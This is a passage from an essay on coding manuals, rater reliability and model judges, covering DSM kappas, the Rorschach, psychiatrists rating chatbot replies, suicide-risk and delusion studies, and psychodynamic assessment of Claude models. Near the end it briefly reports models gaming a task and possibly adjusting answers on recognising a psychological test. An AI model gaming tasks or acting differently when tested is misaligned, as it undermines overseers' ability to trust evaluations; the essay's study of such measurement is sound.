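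An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 video clips. They scowl in 30 of those clips, and also in 90 of the other 900, perhaps because they are concentrating. Scowling is then three times as common in the angry clips as in the others (30% against 10%), which is well above chance. Yet only 30 of the 120 scowls, or 25%, come from angry people. Even if two coders agreed on every scowl, software that labeled each one as anger would be wrong about three-quarters of them.

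Such software is also hard to check. According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily measurement reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so researchers rely on what people report feeling or what observers infer. The accuracy they report therefore measures agreement with someone's judgment.

Supporters of universal expressions also have evidence. The Paul Ekman Group, named after one of the creators of FACS, replied to Barrett that people in radically different cultures can label expressions using a list of emotion words, a result replicated nearly 200 times. Bownds (2020) quotes a study that linked 16 patterns of expression to contexts such as weddings and fireworks. The 12 world regions studied shared 70% of the variance in those links. These findings are serious, but the first concerns what people recognise, and the second links expressions to occasions without measuring what anyone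 felt. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a later study in which actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial poses.

FACS therefore lets researchers limit the effect of the first premise by recording the description and the interpretation separately. When the science changes, a researcher who has stored "action unit 4" can reinterpret it without going back to the video, which would be necessary if only "anger" had been stored.

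### Reliability and the DSM

In the 1960s and 1970s, critics attacked American psychiatry's diagnoses and even the idea of mental illness. Diagnoses varied. In one case, 85% of American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 7% of British ones. Kirk and Kutchins point out in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* that many of the attacks concerned validity, but research psychiatrists concentrated on reliability, which seemed easier to fix.

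In 1974, Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of six older studies using kappa. The values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52, and they described them in phrases such as "only satisfactory", "no better than fair" and "poor". After DSM-III's field trials, its developers called its reliability "quite good" and later "extremely good", although no study had directly compared the new manual with earlier ones.

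The trials for DSM-5 were in some ways a harder test. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, at eleven centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports kappas for 23 diagnoses, including these for adults:

| Diagnosis | Combined kappa | Kappa at individual centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
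| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre only |

Three proposed diagnoses fell below 0.20 and did not become official disorders. The rest ran from 0.20 to 0.78.

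The report of the trials calls kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss described diagnoses with an average kappa of about 0.5 as "no better than fair". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter objecting to the lower standard, notes that a study of children's skin lesions called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". This history supports the fourth premise, because the words used for similar kappas depended on who interpreted them, even though kappa looks like an objective verdict on a manual.

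The low values can be partly defended because earlier trials, for DSM-IV, made agreement easier. They used selected patients and structured interviews, and often had two clinicians watch the same recording. The DSM-5 trials also included patients with several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder, and another thinks PTSD explains everything, they disagree on three of the four diagnoses, even if they observed the same symptoms. DSM-III had dealt with this by letting some disorders rule out others, but later editions removed many of those rules. The number of disorders a patient appears to have therefore depends partly on the manual's rules for counting them.

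Even perfect agreement on a diagnosis would not show that the diagnosis is valid. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in *Transforming Diagnosis* (The Health Care Blog, 2013) that DSM diagnoses rest on consensus about clusters of symptoms. He compared this to classifying heart disease by the nature of the chest pain. His institute had begun a rival framework, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), in 2009, according to Cuthbert and Insel (2013). Researchers using it look for biological and behavioural dimensions that may cut across the DSM's diagnoses. Another alternative, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), groups symptoms that statistically occur together and scores people on dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no diagnosis.

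None of these has replaced the DSM in the clinic. *Lieberman, Insel Issue Joint Statement* (Psychiatric News, 2013) reports that Insel and the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association soon called RDoC and the DSM "complementary, not competing". Biological markers, except those for Alzheimer's disease, are not yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, and clinicians still have to make yes-or-no decisions about treatment.

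But the DSM's editors now accept much of the criticism. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposed structure that would record, alongside the diagnosis, a patient's circumstances, biological factors and symptoms shared by many disorders. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, the committee behind it is also considering giving up the manual's neutrality about the causes of disorders. Developers who build a model judge on the current DSM will probably have to rebuild it as the manual changes.

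### The Rorschach, score by score

For decades, psychologists argued about whether the Rorschach as a whole was valid. In the late 1990s, critics attacked the Comprehensive System, then the usual way of scoring it in the United States, over its norms, reliability and validity. In 2013, Joni Mihura and colleagues reviewed the evidence for 65 scores separately. About 30 had good or excellent support, 10 had modest support and 13 had little or none. No studies had tested whether the remaining 12 measured what they were supposed to.

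Prominent critics accepted the review as trustworthy and dropped their call for a moratorium on the test. The results also largely determined which scores went into a newer system, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System. Any single answer to the question of whether "the Rorschach" was valid would have been wrong for many of the old system's scores.

Critics and defenders still disagree about using the test in court. Critics argued in 2022 that it doesn't meet the standard for legal evidence, and defenders replied that the critics had neglected twenty years of research and set the bar unrealistically high. The defenders also say the test correlates very weakly with questionnaires because the two methods capture different things. That is plausible, but if a mismatch with self-reports can't count against the test, its defenders need evidence from behaviour or diagnosis to support it.

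Both sides of the dispute over the Rorschach object to its use in a Hungarian asylum case, where a psychologist used it and other tests to assess a man's statement that he was gay. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not use such tests for that purpose. Coding the responses carefully doesn't justify a conclusion about something the codes haven't been shown to measure.

### Scale and discretion

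Professionals don't always believe in the schemes they use. Bowker and Star cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the DSM's language with one another and with their accounting departments, though they often don't believe in its categories. Such a psychiatrist can write the code on the form and treat the patient on other grounds. If a code assigned by a model judge goes straight into a database or a training run, there may be no one to exercise that discretion.

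This supports the third premise, but discretion also has drawbacks. It contributed to the gap between American and British psychiatrists, and Grove and Meehl's research suggests that experts see more exceptions than there are. Clinicians who follow a fixed rule at least treat similar patients alike.

The premise also depends on models applying the scheme they receive. In the tests with altered codebooks, small models often used a label's familiar meaning instead of the codebook's definition. When that happens, the theory applied to every case is an unwritten mixture of the manual and the model's training, which is harder to criticise than the manual alone.

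Scale makes any bias more serious. If ten supervisors have different biases, some of these cancel out across a thousand sessions. A single model applies the same bias to every session, so collecting more sessions makes the average more precise but no less biased.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Disagreement over values can persist even when experts share a scheme. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the raters didn't know which model had written which. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it.

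The rubric drew on earlier schemes, including the MISC, and had eight factors, each rated on a five-point scale with descriptions. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing it, then each rated every response independently. The ICCs below measure how well one psychiatrist's ratings could substitute for another's.

| Factor | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
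| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All eight ICCs are below 0.40, the usual minimum in the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues follow. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

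Disagreement was greater on dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, though in their table the figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is marginally higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

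The split on boundaries was much larger. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. The negative alpha reflects these different standards, and doesn't mean that one psychiatrist preferred the responses the other disliked. If A had given every response a 4 and C had given every one a 2, alpha for the two would have been close to −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another.

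In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained how they had judged:

- Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and accepted one that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.
- Expert B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could fail by driving them away.
- Expert C stressed culture and circumstances that a chatbot can't know, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.

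Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging produces a score that reflects nobody's view. This is convincing for boundaries, where a 4 and a 2 average to 3, which represents neither A's standard nor C's.

The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't separate a stable philosophy from ordinary inconsistency. It also had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate philosophy from personal habit. The paper describes a 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. C's averages on these scales were 4.73 and 4.78, so C thought either that nearly all the responses were safe or that nearly all were dangerous. The account of C as consistently severe holds only if 5 means most harmful. Either way, C's harm scores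 varied little, which would itself lower the ICC.

### Would a tighter manual settle it?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Experts who talk for long enough may come to agree out of conformity, and a ruling would force one of them to give up a defensible position.

Still, 90 minutes is short compared with the training MISC coders usually get, and clinicians have agreed far more closely when using VERA-MH, a more specific scheme for judging how chatbots handle suicide risk. Much of the argument over boundaries also depends on a single question that the psychiatrists answered differently. An invented response might read, "That sounds exhausting. A doctor or counsellor could help you work out what to do next."

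| | Expert A's standard | Expert C's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests professional help? | Yes | Yes |
| Claims to be therapy? | No | No |
| States that it is an AI? | No | No |
| Are the boundaries adequate? | Yes | No |

The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first three rows, which are low-inference codes. They would disagree only on the last row, and a reader could see why.

A tighter manual can therefore resolve the split or hide it. If it has coders record the three facts, it removes disagreement about what the response contains and keeps the disagreement about standards visible. If it defines adequate boundaries as including an AI reminder, agreement will rise just as much, but the data will no longer show A's view. Kappa would not distinguish between these two cases.

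Some judgments won't break down this neatly. A coder can record whether a chatbot told a suicidal user to call a crisis line, but whether that was right may depend on the user's age, isolation and history, and on what happened next. More detailed codes can't supply this information if the transcript lacks it. Expert B said that the same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another.

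### Several schemes, and a place for what doesn't fit

Dropping the manual wouldn't remove the assumptions. If a model gives the invented response 8 out of 10, the score still depends on an assumption about whether a chatbot must say what it is, but nobody can tell which assumption was used. People who judge without a manual may not weigh everything either. The psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of harm on separate scales, but the two ratings correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists seem to have relied on one overall sense of risk. The critics are right that a table of codes can look more authoritative than a paragraph of opinion. But both rest on assumptions, and only the written scheme lets a reader find the rule and object to it.

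Objections can also lead to changes, as they did with homosexuality in the DSM. But professional manuals change slowly, and the people they describe often have little say. Even adding a category can be contentious. When the US government decided in 1997 to let people choose more than one race on official forms, many multiracial families supported the change, while several civil rights groups feared it would blur distinctions they needed for policy.

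A developer can use more than one scheme. A model can apply a second manual with little extra work, whereas human coders would need weeks of training. Jafari and colleagues similarly suggest that human experts state their clinical framework before rating, and that the results stay separate for each framework. The invented response would then pass one standard and fail another, instead of getting a 3. A patient with four severe symptoms might get "no" for major depression under the DSM and a high score for distress under HiTOP, and both results would be useful to a clinician. Cases where the schemes conflict are also good candidates for human review.

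Running schemes in parallel has limits. Someone still has to choose the schemes, and all of them may leave out the same people's views. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers might judge chatbots differently from psychiatrists. A model's overall assessment of a session may also push its marks in the same direction under every scheme, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation. And a company could publish only the result that made its product look best, unless it had committed in advance to reporting them all.

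Every scheme also needs a place for what it can't describe. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) discusses options such as "none of the above" and "not applicable", which appear in almost any system of choices. The DSM's "unspecified" diagnoses are categories of this kind. Psychiatry at the Margins reports that clinicians use them very often because so much distress matches no listed disorder, but that the manual has given them almost second-class status. If researchers drop such cases from their totals, the scheme will appear to fit better than it does.

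A model judge also needs an "uncodable" option, defined in the codebook. Ideally, the codebook would separate "no code fits" from "the transcript doesn't contain enough to tell", because only the first points to a gap in the scheme. The developer can then compare how often each occurs in different groups. If 3% of English-language sessions but 20% of Spanish-language ones had remarks that no code fitted, that would be a reason to examine the scheme before comparing the counsellors.

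## Applying schemes made for people to AI systems

A scheme that fits some groups of people badly may fit an AI system worse still. The authors of professional manuals assumed that coders would be observing a person, who has a body, remembers last week's session and has a life outside the room. Researchers now apply these manuals, and rubrics modelled on them, to chatbots. They use the codes to describe different things:

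- an AI's conduct in a professional role, such as whether a chatbot counsellor asks open questions
- its effect on a user, such as whether it strengthens a delusion
- its supposed inner traits, such as anxiety or a habit of denial

Codes for conduct require the fewest assumptions, because a coder can recognise a question whether a person or an AI asks it. Codes for effects also require a user who can change in response. Codes for traits depend on the assumption that something stable underlies the words and that the words reveal it.

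### Ten models as counsellors

Jha and colleagues used MITI 4.2 to score models as motivational interviewers. They had 96 short, handcrafted transcripts and 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in south India. The handcrafted transcripts were based on training videos and remembered conversations with clients, and a psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines as well as she could. Ten models wrote replies to the clients in the handcrafted set, and three of the best then did the same for the real patients.

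On the handcrafted transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least the "fair" level on all four of the main MITI measures, and the count of persuading and confronting was zero for every model. On the real sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first 26 times out of 34 and the psychiatrist 7 times. These are the median results for the real sessions:

| | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
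| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Most of the MITI's behaviour codes, such as Affirm, apply easily to a chatbot because a coder can check them from the words. Even Empathy can be scored if it means that a reply expresses an accurate understanding, although the manual was written for human counsellors, who could be assumed to have the understanding they expressed.

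The two human coders agreed well on most codes, with an ICC of 0.90 for Empathy and 0.94 for complex reflections, but their ICC for Seeking Collaboration was only 0.42. These figures come from 100 transcripts, including 15 in which Gemini played a pushy counsellor. Including such bad sessions widens the range of scores and raises the ICC, so the figures may overstate how well the coders could tell one good model from another.

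The thresholds for good practice are harder to apply. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" is sometimes the most natural and helpful response, but it gets no code, while a complex reflection counts towards competence. The thresholds suit a counsellor who sometimes just listens, but a model that answers every remark with a 45-word reflection will pass them easily. Jha and colleagues call the share of complex reflections unnaturally high.

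The ranking also left out affirming, seeking collaboration and emphasising autonomy, the codes they consider closest to the spirit of the method. In the handcrafted transcripts, the psychiatrist used these more than any model did. The models' prompt described the main skills of motivational interviewing and listed adherence to them as a sign of success, so it included roughly what the coders would be looking for.

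The coders didn't know who had written each reply. This blinding probably worked fairly well, since two other psychiatrists who tried to pick out the AI transcripts were right only 56% of the time. Answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%. But one of the two coders, a psychiatrist, had written the human lines in the handcrafted set and may have recognised her own work.

### A client whose replies never change

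Jha and colleagues kept the clients' words fixed. At each turn, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers then replaced that reply with the psychiatrist's original line before the next turn, so the model never received its own earlier replies. This makes the comparison fair because every model gets the same client, but it removes the client's reaction to what the model wrote.

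In one real session, a patient describes how his father used to gulp undiluted alcohol in the morning. The psychiatrist asks whether the patient didn't want to do that too, and he says no, he never drank or smoked until he had graduated. In Gemini's version, the counsellor instead reflects that the sight crossed a line for the patient. The patient's reply is the same, although the counsellor hasn't asked the question it answers.

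A coder can judge whether Gemini's reflection was apt, but not whether it would have led the patient to say more or whether the patient would have tired of twenty reflections in a row. The MITI covers only the counsellor, so coders can complete the form without this information. But researchers measure adherence to motivational interviewing because they expect it to help clients change, and the evidence for that link comes from human counsellors.

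Models have scored lower when the client could respond to them. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients and averaged 2.5 and 2.7 on the two pairs of MITI global scores. In another study, which used a model as the client, the counsellor models scored between 2 and 3.5. When the client's replies were fixed, the models Jha and colleagues tested scored above 4, and an earlier study with the same design also found scores of about 4. The studies differed in their models, prompts and languages, so the fixed replies may not explain the whole gap. Still, the high scores are much stronger evidence that models can write good single replies than that they can conduct a session.

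### Suicide risk

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a rubric that its developers wrote for chatbots from the start. VERA-MH draws on clinical guidelines and suicide prevention frameworks, but it has no history of professional use behind it. It asks whether the chatbot:

- detects signs of possible risk
- confirms the risk by asking about it directly
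- guides the user to human care
- holds a supportive conversation
- keeps to the limits of an AI

The top rating for each dimension is "Best Practice" and the bottom one is "High Potential for Harm". Between them is a rating for behaviour that is flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, and a fourth rating covers conversations in which the user shows no sign of risk. Raters work through a form of 30 items, and the most serious fault they find determines the rating. A chatbot that never asks about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk gets "High Potential for Harm" on the dimension of confirming risk, even if its replies are kind.

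Bentley and colleagues had models play ten kinds of user in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. A model judge, GPT-4o, used the same rubric and had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would. This figure is fairer than 0.81 because a consensus is easier to match than an individual.

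For a safety test, missed cases matter more than overall agreement. The four model judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that were "High Potential for Harm" in the clinicians' consensus.

Bentley and colleagues all work for Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, and so did the clinicians. Shared habits, company policies and the feedback the clinicians received after every 30 conversations may have raised agreement. The alphas also pool all five dimensions, which can inflate agreement, as it did with the classroom scores.

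### Thirty days of a growing delusion

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied a danger that builds up over many conversations. They wrote 30 messages, one for each day, from a stressed and isolated man. He begins by asking whether companies track his data. By day 15 he takes a friend's defensiveness as a sign of manipulation, and by day 30 he believes the chatbot is his ally in exposing a plot. Fifteen models received the same messages in the same order.

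Four trained psychology students rated every reply. Their main scale had four stages, from naive engagement, in which the model treats the man's fears as questions about technology, to a stable clinical framing, in which it consistently treats them as a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 first used a clinical framing on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never used one.

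Recognising the problem didn't always lead a model to protect the user. Both GPT-5.1 models settled into a clinical framing in the third or fourth week, but never advised the man to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days.

Sterna and colleagues describe Haiku's behaviour as premature medicalisation because it left little time to work with the man on explaining or questioning his experiences. On day 3, the man wrote only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Another clinician might welcome the early warning. The codes establish what Haiku did and when, but calling it premature requires a further clinical judgment.

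### When narrow items raise agreement

VERA-MH's alpha of 0.77 is far above any agreement the three psychiatrists reached when they rated chatbot responses on broad qualities such as empathy and correctness. One likely reason is that broad ratings leave each rater to decide what matters and how much. Two clinicians can disagree about what makes a conversation safe and still agree that the chatbot never asked about suicidal thoughts. But the two studies also differed in training, material and raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrow items.

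Sterna and colleagues' study allows a closer comparison, because the same four students rated the same replies on every item.

| What the students rated | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Stage of recognition (four stages) | 0.76 |
| Education about technology | 0.62 |
| Recommendations | 0.57 |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.49 |
| Certainty of tone | 0.36 |
| Emotional support | 0.35 |
| Education about psychology | 0.27 |
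| Advice to leave the chatbot and seek professional help (yes or no) | 0.17 |

Surprisingly, the students agreed least on the narrowest item. It applied only when the model recommended both ending the conversation and seeing a professional, but some evidently counted any referral to a professional. One student marked it on 6% of the days and another on 38%.

Sterna and colleagues then split the item into two codes, one for any recommendation of professional help and one for explicit advice to limit or stop using the chatbot. Two coders applied the new definitions to 43 of the replies, with kappas of 0.68 for professional help and 0.90 for limiting or stopping use. These coders weren't the same group as before, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, a narrow item seems to help only if its definition can be read just one way and the transcript contains the words needed to decide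 whether the item applies.

The models differed enormously on stage of recognition, with some at the lowest stage for all 30 days and others at the highest for most of them. Differences this large are easy to agree on, so the high alpha for this scale doesn't show that broad scales work just as well.

Narrow items can also produce more extreme disagreements. When VERA-MH's clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", because a single item can move a dimension from the best rating to the worst. If two clinicians differ only over whether the chatbot should have given a crisis line, a reader who sees just their ratings may think they disagreed about the whole conversation. The item-level answers would show that they disagreed on only one item.

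### Effects without a real user

Both studies are about harm to users, but neither involved a user who could be harmed. The coders recorded only what the chatbot did, and the researchers used clinical knowledge to predict how this would affect a person. That is reasonable for a safety test, since nobody should expose suicidal people to a chatbot to see what happens.

The man in Sterna and colleagues' script gets worse whatever the chatbot tells him. After Haiku advises him to stop on day 3, he still returns every day with the next scripted message, so the study can't show whether the advice would have worked. VERA-MH's simulated users do respond to what the chatbot says, but not always as intended. Each profile specified how openly the user would talk about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the profile only 37% of the time. This mismatch matters because a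 chatbot is most likely to miss people who only hint at their suicidal thoughts.

Researchers could test the predictions by comparing these codes with what happens to real users. For example, they could code existing conversations and follow up on whether the users sought help.

### Inkblots and picture stories

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the ten Rorschach cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each model took the test once. The two researchers coded the answers together using the Comprehensive System and didn't measure their agreement.

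Several of the test's assumptions did not hold for the models. GPT-4o answered the standard question, "What might it be?", but the other two gave usable answers only when asked to respond "as a human test-taker", so their answers may reflect that role. Seven of GPT-4o's 15 answers involved human movement. In people, psychologists link such answers to empathy and to bodily memories of moving, but GPT-4o has no body. It also mentioned stories from a childhood it never had, which would count as a false memory in a person.

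The answers would suggest suspicion and fantasies of power if people had given them. Csigó and Cserey warn against this reading and say the results aren't evidence of an "inner world". They attribute the answers to patterns in the training data, which may well include the famous inkblots and advice on interpreting them. When they asked a Claude model to analyse the same transcripts, it described the answers as harmonious and well regulated, and miscounted some of them.

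In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a person makes up stories about ambiguous pictures. Each model wrote 63 stories about seven pictures. Four models then scored the stories using SCORS-G, which rates eight dimensions from 1 to 7, such as understanding why people act as they do and managing aggressive impulses.

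Dzega and colleagues checked these judges on 90 example stories from the scheme's scoring guide. The judges' rank correlations with trained human raters were 0.60 to 0.68. But they did not compare the judges with people on stories written by models, which the judges went on to score. All four judges were also among the 15 models tested, and one, GPT-5, got the highest overall score.

The models scored highest, averaging 6.2 to 6.4, on understanding social causes and on portraying complex and coherent characters. They scored lowest, averaging 4.9 to 5.5, on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards. Dzega and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression. That seems too strong for scores in the upper half of the scale, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have avoided hostile content, either because of their training or because they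 recognised a psychological test.

Newer and larger models generally scored higher, possibly because they tell better stories. Two of the dimensions on which models scored highest correlate with intelligence test scores in people. The scores may therefore describe the stories accurately but provide little evidence about a personality behind them.

### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, describes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist. Only one of the assessment's two parts used a coding scheme.

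The psychiatrist first spent about 20 hours talking with an early version of the model. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which involves looking for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind what someone says, and concluded that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" and its main concerns were loneliness, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth. Anthropic reports no coding manual or second rater for these sessions, so this was one expert's free-form judgment.

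For the second part, the psychiatrist wrote 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts. Of these, 400 were meant to provoke one of eight psychological defences (ways of keeping an uncomfortable feeling out of mind), and 75 were controls. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, coded the replies using what the card calls a clinical coding rubric. It found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's replies, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

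If these percentages cover all 475 prompts, 2% is about ten replies and 4% is about 19, so the difference between Mythos Preview and the two most recent earlier models could be chance. Opus 4 had about 71, which is too large a difference to be chance. But Anthropic does not report how closely the judge agreed with the psychiatrist or any other person. It also does not report separate results for the controls, which could have shown how often the judge finds a defence where there is no conflict.

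Anthropic doesn't say where the rubric came from. Psychologists have an established scheme, the Defense Mechanism Rating Scales (DMRS). *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) describes it as a seven-level hierarchy for coding therapy transcripts and interviews. The table compares the levels listed in *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) with the defences that Anthropic groups as "immature".

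| Defence | DMRS level (7 is the most adaptive) | "Immature" in Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting (seeing people as all good or all bad) | 2 | Yes |
| Denial | 3 | Yes |
| Projection (attributing one's own feelings to others) | 3 | No |
| Rationalisation (finding acceptable reasons) | 3 | No |
| Displacement (moving a feeling to a safer target) | 5 | Yes |
| Reaction formation (showing the opposite feeling) | 5 | No |
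| Undoing (cancelling out a thought or act) | 6 | Yes |
| Intellectualisation (thinking in place of feeling) | 6 | No |

Anthropic counts undoing as immature but not projection or rationalisation, although undoing is near the top of the DMRS and the other two are lower. The psychiatrist may have had good reasons for this grouping, but the card doesn't give them. The card also describes intellectualisation as part of a "mature and healthy" style in the long sessions, but includes it in a test of maladaptive defences, where it was the most common defence found.

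The DMRS also includes adaptive defences, such as humour and altruism, which Anthropic's test didn't look for, so the 2% figure doesn't show that the model rarely uses defences as the DMRS defines them. Each prompt was a single turn, so the judge also lacked the earlier conversation that a coder would normally use to decide whether an abstract answer was evasive.

### Are these codes evidence about the model?

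Anthropic argues that Claude behaves in many human-like ways, so methods for assessing people may reveal something about its character and possible wellbeing. The company adds that the psychiatrist who assessed Claude didn't treat psychodynamic concepts as evidence that the underlying processes are the same as in humans. On this reading, a code is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and is useful if it helps predict what the model will do elsewhere. Anthropic lists predictions, including that the model may be mildly rigid and that it will suppress distress to perform well. The prediction about rigidity could be tested on ordinary tasks without settling whether the model feels anything.

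"Intellectualisation" is difficult to apply to an AI system because it describes more than behaviour. A coder who uses it claims that the reply is abstract where one would expect feeling, and also that the abstraction keeps an uncomfortable feeling away. The coder can check the first claim in the transcript but has to infer the second. Codes such as Parikh's "held" and "folded" don't require this inference. A clinician coding a person's reply can base the inference on the person's life history and later behaviour, and can reasonably assume that there are feelings to defend against.

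With a model, training offers another explanation. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview separately, found that the model's behaviour and beliefs about itself closely matched the document Anthropic uses to describe Claude's intended character. The fall from 15% to 2% could mean that newer models are less conflicted or that they have learned to answer emotional questions more directly, and the codes would be the same in either case.

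Eleos also found that Mythos Preview's stated preferences among tasks were fairly consistent, but that among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. The model tended to report a preference for creative and complex work, but didn't choose that work over concrete and simple tasks. Any scheme that infers traits from a model's descriptions of itself may therefore misjudge how the model behaves.

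Researchers can examine a model's internal activity directly, a source of evidence that clinicians lack for people. In one test described in the card, a tool returned nothing through 847 attempts, and Anthropic saw the model's internal representation of "desperate" rise gradually. In some other cases, representations of negative emotions rose before the model did something undesirable, such as gaming a task. If replies coded as defensive showed a similar pattern and the controls didn't, the codes would have some support beyond the wording of the replies. Anthropic doesn't report that comparison for the 475 prompts. Even a clear match would show only that the model represents the emotion, not that it feels it.

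Repeating the assessment on a later model would also help, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no psychiatric assessment in its contents. It describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its self-reports and says the model repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against its internal states. A psychiatrist might code that as insight in a person, but in a model it could be another product of training.

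## What coded judgments let people check

When a model judge gives a reply the code "intellectualisation", a reader who disagrees can compare the reply with the manual's definition and explain why it doesn't fit. If the judge had only rated the reply 6 out of 10 for psychological health, the reader would have nothing specific to dispute. This is the main argument that manuals help with oversight, meaning a person's ability to find and correct the judge's errors.

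### What a reviewer can do with a code

To check a judgment, people need the written rule as much as the passage. Peng and colleagues describe a judge that gave credit for an answer in English because the user had written in English. The judge was applying a general norm instead of the stated criterion. Another criterion required a coding agent to read files before editing them, but a judge counted a newly created file as already known. Without the written criteria, both verdicts could seem reasonable.

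People can also count codes, and some errors are obvious from the counts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), software recorded a judge's verdicts on 200 answers from a small model as 190 correct, none incorrect and 10 retracted. The researchers knew that the zero was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers. The software had searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". Because the researchers had stored the transcripts, they could fix the software and grade everything again within minutes. Stored transcripts also let a developer apply two versions of a codebook, or two judges, to the same material and list every code that changed.

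Each code has its own error rate, so a clinic could have a person check only the codes the judge gets wrong most often.

When two judges disagree about a code, a person knows which passage and rule to check. Sometimes the human coder is wrong. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), models flagged studies that people had mistakenly left out of a literature review. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) reports that a model's apparent error rates rose slightly over the last 200 documents, possibly because the human coders were tiring.

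### Do codes and quotations help reviewers?

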